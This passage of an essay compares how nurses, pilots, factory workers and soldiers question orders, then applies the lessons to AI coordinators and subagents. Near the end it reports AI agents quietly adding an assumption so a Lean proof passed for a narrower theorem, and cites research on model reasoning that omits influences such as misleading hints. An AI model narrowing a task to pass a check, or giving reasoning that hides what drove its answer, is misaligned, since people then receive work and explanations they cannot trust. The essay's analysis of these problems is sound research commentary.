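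CRM's effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Flying has become safer since 1980, but planes, warning systems and simulators have improved too. Noort and colleagues compared accidents before and after 1981, when CRM was starting to spread. Crews in the later accidents responded better to concerns but raised fewer of them, contrary to what the researchers expected. This may be because people don't need to repeat themselves if the captain listens. CRM may also have prevented the accidents that speaking up could prevent, which would have removed those flights from the sample.

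The trends also depended on a country's power distance, an index of how far its people accept unequal power. Speaking up and listening changed over the years only at airlines from countries with low scores. Junior crew members were about 1.5 times less likely to raise a hazard when the score was 50 points higher, roughly half the scale. But captains in high-scoring countries did not listen noticeably worse, so expecting a bad reaction may matter more than getting one.

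These comparisons are rough because airlines adopted CRM at different times and the study assigned each crew the culture of the country where its airline was registered. They are consistent with CRM helping, but other changes over the same decades could also explain them.

### Two telephone experiments with nurses

The best-known experiment on obedience in hospitals appears to show that nurses will do almost anything a doctor orders, but a later version had nearly the opposite result.

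Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study by Charles Hofling and colleagues in which a man calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned nurses on night duty. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. The drug was not on the ward's approved list, hospital rules banned orders by telephone, and none of the nurses had met Dr. Smith. He said he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

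In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a familiar sedative. They used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and let the nurses talk to colleagues as usual.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Unknown | Known by name |
| Drug | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
| Colleagues | Usually nobody to ask | Free to consult |
| Nurses telephoned | 22 | 18 |
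| Nurses who began to carry out the order | 21 | 2 |

Both samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence intervals are about 77% to nearly 100% for Hofling's nurses and 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's.

Because three conditions changed at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Knowing the doctor might make nurses less willing to refuse, since they would have to work with him again, or more willing, since they could question him later. The effects of the other two changes are easier to predict. A nurse who knows Valium can see that the dose is dangerous without having to trust the label over the doctor, and a colleague can confirm it.

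Hofling's interviews support this reading. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. Courage would not have helped the nurses who missed the overdose, and those who saw it lacked the knowledge to be confident that the doctor was wrong. But the nurses also said that doctors got angry when someone refused a telephone order, so fear may have played a part.

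A plain subcall is in a similar position to Hofling's nurses. It often receives a question about something unfamiliar from a caller it can't check, and it has nobody to consult. Making it less deferential would help only if it had already noticed that something was wrong.

Hofling's group also asked 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital how they would respond to the telephone call, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison with the 21 nurses who complied is imperfect, because these were different people, mostly students, and they were under no pressure. Still, asking workers whether they would challenge a bad instruction is probably a poor way to find out.

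### Challenging a senior anesthetist

Modern experiments use mannequins and actors. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) describes a simulation in which a supervisor ordered trainee anesthetists to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most trainees obeyed. When the researchers had made the team non-hierarchical, most did not even question the order. The patient's refusal was clear, so ignorance is a less convincing explanation here than it was for Hofling's nurses. But the patient's life was at risk, which may have made the order seem defensible.

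Two later simulations, also summarized by Simply Psychology, found more resistance:

- Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had a senior doctor give 48 pediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart drug. Half of the teams followed it. They were more likely to do so if the doctor acted in a more hierarchical way and if team members did not challenge one another well.
- Violato and colleagues (2022) had an actor play a senior anesthetist who kept trying and failing to insert a breathing tube. Of 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students, 38 challenged him directly.

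These percentages suggest that many trained people challenge a senior colleague and many do not, depending on the situation. They aren't directly comparable, because refusing an order is different from telling a doctor to stop what he is doing.

Hierarchy does not always make people speak up less. In recordings of 39 simulated care teams, Burtscher (2020) found that hierarchy had no significant effect on how often nurses spoke up. But frequency is an imperfect measure. Trainee doctors have described phrasing objections as questions to avoid conflict, and such questions, like the first officer's about fuel, would count as speaking up even if nobody recognized them as objections.

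### Does training remove the authority gradient?

The evidence suggests that training helps people deal with the authority gradient but does not remove it. Friedman's trainees learned to challenge a supervisor more effectively, but the supervisor still had authority over them. Sydor's team tried to flatten the hierarchy, and most trainees still obeyed. Among the crews Noort and colleagues studied, responses to concerns improved after CRM began, but only in some countries.

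Aviation has worked on this problem for longer than medicine and still has not solved it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB renewed its call for assertiveness training for first officers after a 2009 crash in which the first officer had not pressed the captain about his decision to continue an approach while they were struggling with faulty wing flaps. Crew resource management (CRM) training was already compulsory for US airlines, but the NTSB wanted role-playing or simulator exercises in which first officers practice objecting and captains practice encouraging them to do so. In a dissertation on 1,600 experienced pilots at a large US airline, Perkins also found that pilots keep concerns to themselves and that more advanced training in interpersonal skills can reduce this.

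A 2019 review summarized by Simply Psychology covered 48 studies of speaking up in medicine, aviation and other risky activities, and listed 256 factors that influence it. Most of the studies relied on self-reports. Researchers who reviewed research on speaking up in operating rooms think hospitals can change most of the barriers, such as hierarchy and culture, but expect significant improvement only if hospitals also teach staff why speaking up matters. Teaching alone is unlikely to be enough, because a nurse who has learned to say "I am concerned" will probably stop saying it if the surgeon shouts at her and the hospital takes his side.

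Some of the authority gradient is deliberate. A crew with ten minutes of fuel left needs someone who can settle an argument, and captains usually have more experience than first officers. CRM therefore leaves the final decision with the captain in almost every case, but aims for the captain to hear what the others know first.

The gradient can also change what junior people think before they say anything. In *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, Fabre (2022) asked 17 student pilots to decide in 50 scenarios whether to land or break off the approach, first alone and then alongside a uniformed captain who had been told to land in all but the most extreme cases. The students moved somewhat towards the captain's willingness to take risks. A challenge script doesn't help a first officer who has come to agree with the captain. However, the sample was tiny and the students were not yet qualified, so experienced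 first officers may be less easily swayed.

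## Do workers use a formal right to stop the work?

First officers and nurses who speak plainly still depend on the captain or surgeon to act. Some employers go further and let any worker stop the work. Toyota's factories have a cord above the assembly line for this purpose, and workers pull it thousands of times a week. Companies in dangerous industries often have a policy called stop-work authority, which lets anyone halt a job that looks unsafe. There is much less evidence that workers use this authority, and nobody used it to prevent the explosion that killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010.

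### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord?

The cord is called an andon cord, after a Japanese word for a paper lantern. Workers pull it when a part is faulty, when they need help or when they fall behind.

Falling behind is easy to notice because Toyota specifies each job in detail. Spear and Bowen (1999), in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*, describe how workers in Georgetown, Kentucky, install a front seat. The job has seven tasks and takes 55 seconds, during which the car moves through the worker's area. Marks on the floor divide the area into tenths. The fourth task should be finished after 31 seconds, so a worker who is still doing it at the sixth mark, 33 seconds in, can see that something is wrong.

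A Toyota booklet from 1992, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), describes most of what happens next:

1. The worker pulls the cord, which lights a lamp with the station's number on a large signboard.
2. The line keeps moving while the team leader hurries over to help.
3. If they fix the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
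4. If they don't, the line stops at the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends.
5. Afterwards they look for the cause, and may change the instructions for the job or retrain the worker.

The leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line stops, according to a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier that Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) summarizes. The line stops at a fixed position, where the other workers are also between steps, so the stop doesn't interrupt them halfway through a task and cause new mistakes. At first the stop affects only one segment of the line, because small stocks of cars between segments, worth up to about 10 minutes of work, keep the next segment running.

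Most pulls of the andon cord bring help without stopping any part of the line, and the system would be unworkable otherwise. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites Toyota's virtual tour of the Georgetown plant, which put the average at 5,000 pulls a day. The plant was building about 2,000 vehicles a day, or one for every 2.5 pulls. If each pull had stopped a segment of the line for ten seconds, the stops would have added up to almost 14 hours a day.

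A BBC report cited in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) gives a much lower figure for the same plant, about 2,000 pulls a week. The two counts may cover different years or different parts of the plant. Even at the lower count, pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job.

Toyota also decides in advance who will answer a call for help. Spear and Bowen found that in most other plants any supervisor could respond, so "when something is everyone's problem it becomes no one's problem". At Toyota each worker has one designated helper, who should solve the problem within the worker's cycle, which is 55 seconds for the seat. A helper who can't solve it has a designated helper too. In some plants this chain of escalation has three to five links and ends with the plant manager.

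Help that comes too late counts as a second problem to investigate. Perhaps the signal was unclear, or the helper had too many other calls or too little skill.

### The cord at General Motors and Ford

General Motors used to have a rule that the assembly line could never stop, and everybody there knew it, according to a passage from the radio program This American Life quoted on the website inks. Managers believed that workers didn't want to work and would stop the line all the time if they could. Hundreds of badly assembled cars stood outside the plants, some with parts missing.

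In 1984 GM and Toyota opened a joint factory in Fremont, California, called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. It used Toyota's production system, including the cord, and most of its first workers came from a GM plant that had closed on the same site. NUMMI became one of the most efficient car plants in the United States, and its cars were near the top of the quality ratings, according to O'Reilly's *New United Motors Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI)* (1998).

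So GM's assumption about its workers was wrong, at least under different management. The cord's contribution is unclear because Toyota changed the training, the jobs and the supervision at the same time. Toyota's system also had critics on the shop floor, and Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* argues that it made jobs more repetitive and stressful.

GM then tried to bring the system to its plant in Van Nuys, California, and failed. Lean Blog (2010) reports that Larry Spiegel, a manager who had worked at NUMMI, said too many people at Van Nuys were convinced they didn't need to change. Workers didn't believe GM's threat to close the plant. This is a manager's account, and it doesn't describe what happened to workers who tried to stop the line.

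Workers at a Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, had similar cords but pulled them only twice a week in 2007, about a thousandth as often as Toyota's workers. Ford is unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

Liker later gave Lean Blog a more complicated explanation. Ford had worked with former Toyota employees and created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare Dearborn with a similar plant that had no such leaders, and might abolish the role if the comparison showed no benefit. Liker thinks the approach would have succeeded with more time, but acknowledges he can't prove it.

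Some car workers still report pressure to keep the line moving. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) collects employee reviews of several plants. In one from 2020, a worker at BMW in South Carolina wrote, "Dont stop the line for anything." Unhappy employees are probably more likely to write reviews, so we can't tell from these how common the pressure is.

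The earlier formula for speaking up helps explain why use of the same cord varies so much. At Georgetown, the chance that somebody acts on a pull is close to 100%, and pulling the cord takes little effort. But the worker gains little personally, because catching a loose seat bolt benefits a customer the worker will never meet. Even a small chance of a scolding can therefore be enough to keep workers from pulling the cord.

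### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon were preparing to leave a newly drilled oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP ran the well, and a contractor, Transocean, owned the rig. Both companies had told everyone on board that they could stop unsafe work.

That evening the crew ran a negative-pressure test to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure in the well and watched whether it built up again. If the well was sealed, the pressure should have stayed at zero, but it kept rising in the drill pipe, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A BP supervisor insisted on another test using a separate pipe, the kill line, and nothing flowed from it. The drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds, and the two readings could not both be right if both pipes were open to the same well.

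Members of the drilling crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect" caused by heavy fluid higher up. The supervisors accepted this, declared the test a success and continued the job. About two hours later, gas from the well reached the rig and exploded.

Federal investigators listed the failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. But the people running the test had apparently convinced themselves that the well was safe, and a right to stop dangerous work is of little use when workers don't see the danger. The same was true of the nurses who didn't notice the overdose.

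They did have a reading they couldn't properly explain. The presidential commission on the disaster found that neither company had trained them to interpret the test, and that BP had no enforced policy requiring them to call shore about confusing data. Such a rule would have applied as soon as the readings disagreed, whether or not anyone felt alarmed.

### What does the US offshore rule require?

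In April 2013, the US offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), made stop-work authority compulsory for oil and gas operators in federal waters through its rule *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*. The relevant sections of the regulations, published by eCFR, are 250.1930 and 250.1931.

Everyone on the facility has the authority and responsibility to halt an operation or decline an assigned task if there is an "imminent risk or danger", meaning one that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops safely.

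Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" determines that there is no imminent danger or that it has passed. Each facility must have one such person, and everyone must know who it is. If several rigs or vessels are working together, one person has this authority over all of them. The decision to resume must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable.

The operator's procedures must grant workers the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal", and the operator must train new personnel in it. BSEE can fine or disqualify operators whose safety programs don't comply. But the two sections give no remedy to a worker who suffers reprisals.

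The rule would have changed less on the Deepwater Horizon than it might seem, because the crew already had permission to stop the work. It does make clear who settles a disagreement, but only after somebody has decided that danger is imminent.

In Ontario, Canada, the employer has less say in the decision. According to the Ontario Ministry of Labour's *Right to refuse or to stop work*, if a worker has reasonable grounds to keep refusing a job after the employer has responded, a government inspector investigates and decides. In the meantime, the employer may offer the job to someone else but must tell that person about the refusal. Without this rule, an employer could keep asking until it found a worker who hadn't noticed the problem.

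### How often do people stop work?

Good counts of how often workers use formal stop-work authority are hard to find. A practitioner quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says people hesitate to use it because they are new, intimidated or under pressure from colleagues. Researchers who have looked more closely put more weight on the circumstances of the job.

In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues concluded from focus groups that whether workers stop depends on job security, experience and support from managers, as well as individual willingness. Formal policies also helped, since workers could cite them as their reason for stopping.

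Focus groups rely on what people say they do, but *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on observation. A researcher spent three months at a water company and rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped work. Operators who worked alone handed over almost half of their jobs, in whole or in part, and on more than half of the days observed, at least one crew left a job unfinished.

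Crews usually stopped because someone else could do the job better. Another crew had the right equipment or more people, the job would run past the end of the shift, or the repair would cut off customers' water around dinner time. They returned the job to the dispatchers with a description of what it needed. The dispatchers didn't ask them to justify the decision. New operators saw learning when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

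Some of these jobs were ill-posed from the start because members of the public had reported leaks without knowing what they were looking at. Some descriptions were so vague that the first crew's real task was to find out what work was needed, and the dispatchers expected that crew to hand the job back.

Safety checklists implied that crews should stop if they couldn't meet a requirement, but they had little direct effect. All but one of the crews said that some items were impossible. These crews ticked those items, crossed them or left them blank, and did the job anyway. Stopping would only have passed the same impossible item to the next crew. The researcher saw one stop that matched a checklist requirement. An operator who knew the requirement but hadn't opened the checklist realized that a job was beside a railway and asked for someone to watch for trains.

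The best predictor of whether a crew stopped was whether stopping would get the job done better. Crews were more likely to carry on if the job was urgent and no other crew was free, or if they had already dug a hole that would be dangerous to leave open.

The study covers only one company, and Havinga and colleagues counted every job that a crew didn't finish as planned, including those stopped for convenience. It is much easier to hand over a job that the dispatcher is happy to reassign than to stop one that a supervisor wants finished, and the study doesn't show how often these operators would have stopped a job against a supervisor's wishes.

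### The two designs compared

| | Toyota's cord | US offshore stop-work rule |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | Any abnormality, including falling behind | Imminent risk of serious harm |
| Cost of one use | Usually less than a minute of a team leader's time | A halted operation |
| Speed of response | A leader arrives within seconds | Others must stop at once, but the decision to resume has no deadline |
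| If nobody responds | The line stops | Work stays stopped |
| Afterwards | A search for the cause | A written record of the decision to resume |

Both designs put the burden on the person who wants to continue. Columbia's engineers had the burden themselves, because no pictures would be taken unless a manager agreed to ask for them. A captain can say "Okay" to a hint about fuel and keep circling, but if a team leader ignores the cord, the line soon stops. Lean Blog describes a hospital whose "stop the line" system for patient safety sent alerts to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail, so the work continued if nobody checked the messages.

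The designs differ most in how sure a worker has to be. A Toyota worker can pull the cord because a bolt feels odd. The pull works as a clarifying question to the leader, who helps decide whether the problem matters, and the line stops if nobody answers. An offshore worker has to conclude, often alone, that there is imminent danger before using the formal right.

### Do cheap stops cause too many false alarms?

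GM once worried, reasonably, that if stopping the work was easy, people might do it for trivial reasons or to get a rest. Every unnecessary stop costs money.

Toyota's answer is to make false alarms cheap enough to tolerate. Suppose a pull takes up $2 of the team leader's time and a badly fitted seat costs $200 to repair once the car has left the line. Pulling is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance of a real fault, so 98 false alarms out of 100 would be acceptable. If every pull stopped the line at a cost of $2,000, it would lose money even when the worker was right, unless it also prevented the same fault in at least ten other cars. That is why the search for the cause matters so much. (The cord is also a poor way to get a rest, since it brings a supervisor within seconds.)

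Toyota encourages workers to pull the cord when they are unsure. Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* describes the attitude as "If in doubt [about a concern], pull the cord!" When workers try to solve a problem themselves first, as Spear and Bowen note many managers elsewhere prefer, each worker decides when a problem is big enough to mention, and the evidence of its cause may be gone by the time anyone hears about it. Taiichi Ohno, one of the creators of Toyota's system, said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad, according to Miller.

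Stops and mistakes both cost far more offshore. If an hour's halt costs $40,000 and a blowout costs $10 billion, an hour spent checking pays for itself even if it has only a 1 in 250,000 chance of preventing a blowout. The company should want its workers to stop over very slight doubts, and a rule about imminent danger doesn't encourage that. A quick call to an engineer on shore would cost less than a stop and might settle most of these doubts.

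The published counts of cord pulls don't show how many were false alarms, so Toyota's answer to the problem of false alarms depends mainly on each one causing little disruption. The disruption stays small only if problems are fairly rare and somebody is free to respond. Liker and Meier warn factories not to install cords until they have a stable process and enough capable team leaders, because otherwise the calls for help will overwhelm the people meant to answer them.

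## Can passing down the purpose of a task replace questions about it?

Toyota's cord works because a team leader is always a few steps away. Soldiers often can't reach the person who gave them an order, and by the time they can, the situation may have changed. Armies therefore try to answer some questions in advance by telling subordinates the purpose of an order. AI systems can likewise add a little text to a subcall to explain its purpose. But a worker that knows what answer the caller hopes for may be biased toward giving it.

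### Mission command

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, the reformers who rebuilt it came to believe that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would respond faster if they could make decisions themselves. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave the details to subordinates. He thought a commander who kept intervening would end up taking on more of other people's work than he could handle. Prussian officers put these ideas into practice in three wars, and the German army wrote them into its regulations in 1888.

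The central tool of mission command (*Auftragstaktik* in German) is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Under the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, and then do whatever best achieves the intent. They have a duty to do this, and an officer who carries out a pointless order to the letter has failed in that duty.

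Subordinates still have to talk to their commander. If they have time, they should report what has changed and recommend a course of action before departing from orders. If they can't reach the commander, or would lose a brief opportunity by waiting, they should act first and report later. In ordinary circumstances, they announce what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it. Work therefore continues if the commander doesn't respond, unlike at Toyota, where the line stops if nobody responds to the cord.

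One reason to keep reporting is that units depend on one another. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a destination and told them not to signal for more men or vehicles during the fighting. Once, a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Each commander knew the purpose, but nobody coordinated them.

### What goes into an order?

A full US Army order has five paragraphs, covering topics from the enemy's position to supplies and radio arrangements. Here are the four elements that matter most for delegation, applied to the bus depot, where the coordinator originally asked only "Can the depot handle the new buses?"

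| Element | For the depot worker |
|---|---|
| Task | Find out how many electric buses the depot can charge overnight |
| Purpose | The council is deciding whether to replace all 80 buses next year |
| End state | The council knows how many electric buses could run from this depot, and what prevents the rest |
| Constraints | The 12 night routes keep running, and the answer is due on Friday |

Suppose the worker finds enough power for 80 buses but room to park only 50 beside chargers. Someone asked only about power would answer "80", but knowing the end state makes it clear that the answer should include the parking problem.

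The U.S. Army advises commanders to state their intent in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember, without instructions on how to do the job. Commanders find this hard. At an Army training center, one brigade commander wrote a long statement of intent that consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied, somewhat frustrated, that if the battalion failed, another unit would not be able to get through. That answer, which he gave only because he was asked, was probably a better statement of purpose than the one he had written.

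### The backbrief

A worker has to notice that something is unclear before asking a clarifying question. Armies also have subordinates explain the assignment back to the commander, a check that doesn't depend on the subordinate noticing a problem.

*Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a US Army newsletter, distinguishes two briefs that subordinates give. In a confirmation brief, given immediately after the order, they explain the intent, their own task and purpose, and how their mission relates to those of other units. In a backbrief, they explain how they plan to carry out the mission. An older newsletter, *Types of Rehearsals*, uses "backbrief" for both and recommends another backbrief whenever people are tired or a new commander joins.

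The check can also reveal the commander's mistakes. According to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a confirmation brief helps senior commanders find gaps in the plan. If the routes worker had to explain how 12 buses would charge and run at the same time, the coordinator would probably notice the contradiction.

Backbriefs are cheap if they happen before the worker leaves the room. In the depot example, a wrong survey would waste $8,000 and a question would cost $1,000, mostly because of the delay. A backbrief that takes $100 of the coordinator's time and causes no delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.25% chance of preventing the wrong survey, and it can do so even when the worker doesn't suspect a problem.

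But people can repeat an order accurately and still misunderstand it. *Types of Rehearsals* warns that backbriefs find fewer problems than physically practicing the plan, and reports that 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centers rehearsed only with backbriefs.

### Do subordinates act as their commander intended?

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether statements of intent work when a plan breaks down. They studied four active-duty US Army battalions, each with a battalion commander and four company commanders.

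The battalion commanders received a realistic brigade order and wrote their own orders, including statements of intent. The company commanders then wrote orders for their companies and briefed them back to the battalion commanders. An investigator read all the orders and invented two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next.

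Each battalion commander first described how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether their decisions matched his intent.

| Result | Episodes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander judged that the decisions matched | 17 |
| Of these, matched only because the company commander had misread the situation | 3 |
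| Of these, differed substantially, but the company commander was "thinking along the right lines" | 3 |
| Matched for the right reasons | 11 |

This study is usually cited for the last figure, 34%. That may be slightly low, because a battalion commander who is happy with a different decision has arguably got what he wanted. Counting those three episodes raises the figure to 44%. The sample is also small. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 34% would be about 20% to 52%, but each company commander faced two of them, so they weren't independent.

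Company commanders who matched the intent had referred to it while thinking aloud, and those who didn't match it generally had not. Some of those who didn't match it stuck to their assigned mission even though an event nearby had put the battalion's aim at risk. A few refused to act without more information, and some made tactical errors that no statement of purpose could have prevented. In some cases the two commanders disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant.

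The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, but the results showed no link between time served and success. They had all given backbriefs, but those covered the original plan and didn't show how anyone would respond if it failed. Shattuck and Woods suggest checking understanding with hypothetical situations instead. The coordinator could ask the depot worker, "What will you do if the power company doesn't reply by Thursday?"

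They also blame the statements of intent, which often described one route to the goal in detail that became useless when something unexpected blocked the route. But the study had no comparison group of company commanders who received orders without a statement of intent. It therefore shows that intent often failed to produce the right decision, but not how much worse the results would have been without it.

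### The Charge of the Light Brigade

On October 25, 1854, during the Crimean War, the British commander Lord Raglan was watching the Battle of Balaclava from a ridge high above the valley. He believed Russian troops on a line of low hills were about to remove British guns they had captured that morning. He sent his cavalry a written order to advance rapidly and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns".

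Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was down in the valley and could not see those guns. He could see only those of a Russian battery at the far end, more than a mile away. He asked the messenger, Captain Louis Nolan, which guns Raglan meant. By Lucan's account, Nolan waved toward the end of the valley and said that the enemy and the guns were there.

Lord Cardigan, who led the Light Brigade, objected that there were Russian guns in front and on both sides. Lucan replied that they had no choice but to obey. About 670 men charged the wrong guns, and more than 100 of them died, including Nolan.

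Raglan's order included its purpose, which was to stop the enemy from carrying away guns. This suggested that he did not mean the battery at the end of the valley, which nobody was moving and which was in position and ready to fire. Lucan also had an earlier order to look for a chance to recover the hills. He may have missed these clues, but he noticed that the new order was unclear and asked a good question. The messenger could not change the order or consult Raglan, who had marked it "Immediate".

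A backbrief would probably have prevented the charge, since Raglan would surely have objected to "We will attack the battery at the end of the valley." But someone would have had to ride up the ridge and back while, as Raglan saw it, the Russians removed the guns. Writing "the guns on the hills" in the order would have been much easier. Raglan probably didn't think of it because the order wasn't ambiguous from where he stood.

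### Telling AI subagents what their work is for

The same problem has arisen in AI systems that delegate. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system it had built, in which a lead model assigns searches to helper models called subagents. At first the lead model gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, elements similar to those in a military order.

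That is an engineering account and doesn't measure how much each part helped. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, ran a small experiment on context. In their system, a main model delegates all the work to subagents. It writes each subagent's instruction, chooses its tools, and passes on the earlier findings that seem relevant. They compared passing on these selected findings with passing on none and with passing on everything, using 50 questions from GAIA, a test of research and reasoning tasks.

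| Context for the subagent | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Everything the main model had | 42 |
| A selection by the main model | 46 |

These totals come from the results that Ruan and colleagues give for each difficulty level. Two of their reported averages don't match those results. They report 86% with no context and 96% with a selection, but the totals work out to 84% and 92%. Either way, a lead of a few questions out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

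The experiment also probably didn't test the effect of withholding the original question. The paper describes the first group as receiving only an instruction, but the prompt it prints for these subagents has a separate field for the original question, and the researchers changed only the context field. So all three groups probably received the purpose of their work. They differed in how much information they received about earlier attempts.

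One of the system's successful runs shows how knowing a task's purpose can help a subagent catch a false premise. The root question was how many figures in a museum's set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. The main model told a subagent to examine the set and suggested some catalogue numbers, which were wrong. The subagent reported that those numbers belonged to unrelated artworks, and the main model corrected its next instruction. If the subagent had been given only the numbers and a request to count hands, it could have returned a count for the wrong pictures.

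Knowing the goal isn't always enough, though. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) asked a team of AI agents to prove a theorem from quantum physics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted the proof because the narrower theorem was true.

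The researchers caught such problems by reviewing a "blueprint", a readable account of what the agents were proving and how the parts fitted together, which works like a backbrief. They pointed out which statement was wrong and left the repair to the agents, as a Prussian general might have done. But the review came after the agents had built many results on the extra assumption, so this was one of the mistakes that took the most work to correct. Lu and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in large projects of this kind is making sure the agents prove what people intended.

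### The case for withholding the root question

Knowing the purpose can also bias a worker. Suppose the root question is "The mayor has promised electric buses by next year. Can we do it?" A depot worker who sees this may report "yes" when the answer is doubtful. Every other worker in the tree may do the same, and the coordinator will then receive several answers that seem to confirm one another.

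In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) withheld the original question for this reason. A language model's step-by-step explanation may leave out what influenced the answer, such as a hint from the user. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions using each of three methods. In the first, chain of thought, the model reasoned freely before answering. In the second, it split the question into subquestions and answered them all in one context, where it could also see the original question. In the third, factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question.

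| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, original visible | Subquestions, original withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading hint, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| Sensitivity of the answer to mistakes inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Using separate contexts protected the model from misleading hints, but splitting up the question while the original remained visible did not. In the last row, a higher score means that the model relied more on its stated reasoning. Most of the improvement there came from using subquestions at all, even with the original question in view.

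Withholding the original question lowered accuracy by about four points. One likely reason is that some subquestions made no sense by themselves. While developing their prompts, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that a worker could not answer in isolation, and they added examples to correct this.

If we take the averages at face value, withholding the question would be more accurate than chain of thought only when more than about 55% of questions contained a misleading hint. But people who supervise a model by reading its reasoning may accept a few more mistakes to get reasoning they can trust. The size of the trade-off may differ for current models, which are much more capable than the one in this experiment.

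### How much purpose should a worker get?

The four bus questions show which defects a worker could detect using the root question, "Should the city electrify its bus fleet next year?"

| Subtask | What the root question adds | What the worker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Depot: missing information | Anything that could stop the buses running is relevant | The number of buses |
| Routes: contradictory requirements | A reason to suggest keeping some diesel buses for the night routes | Permission to relax a requirement |
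| Grant: false premise | Little help in noticing that the grant has closed | Up-to-date facts about the grant |
| List price: irrelevance | The buses have to arrive next year | Knowledge of the two-year waiting list |

Purpose helps most with irrelevance, which is almost impossible to detect without it. It helps least with false premises, unless the purpose describes what the worker should find, as it did with the zodiac figures. (It also can't reveal that a sensible subquestion belongs to a bad plan if the plan itself is hidden.)

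A root question of nine words costs almost nothing to pass on, even to 1,000 subcalls. If the coordinator also passed on a 20,000-word history, the subcalls would have to read 20 million words between them, and the GAIA results give no sign that this would help. Deep in a tree, the root question may be too remote to be useful. A worker looking up the rating of one transformer learns more from "How many chargers can this depot power?" than from a question about the whole fleet. The U.S. Army has each commander's intent fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, and a tree could similarly give each subcall its caller's question and the one above that. The cost would then stay roughly the same at any depth. (Another option is to let a subcall look up the questions above it when it needs them.)

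The coordinator can limit bias by separating the purpose from the hoped-for answer. For example, it can tell the list-price worker, "This is for a decision about buying buses for next year," which shows that delivery dates matter without mentioning the mayor's promise. That won't work if the purpose itself is biased, as when a company wants evidence that its product is safe. The coordinator may then do better to give some workers the purpose and others only the question, and compare their answers.

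Knowing the purpose also makes a worker more likely to rewrite the task, for example by pricing only buses that can arrive in time. An officer who departed from orders in this way would have to report it, but a subcall that can return only a number cannot report the change.

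## How many questions can a manager absorb?

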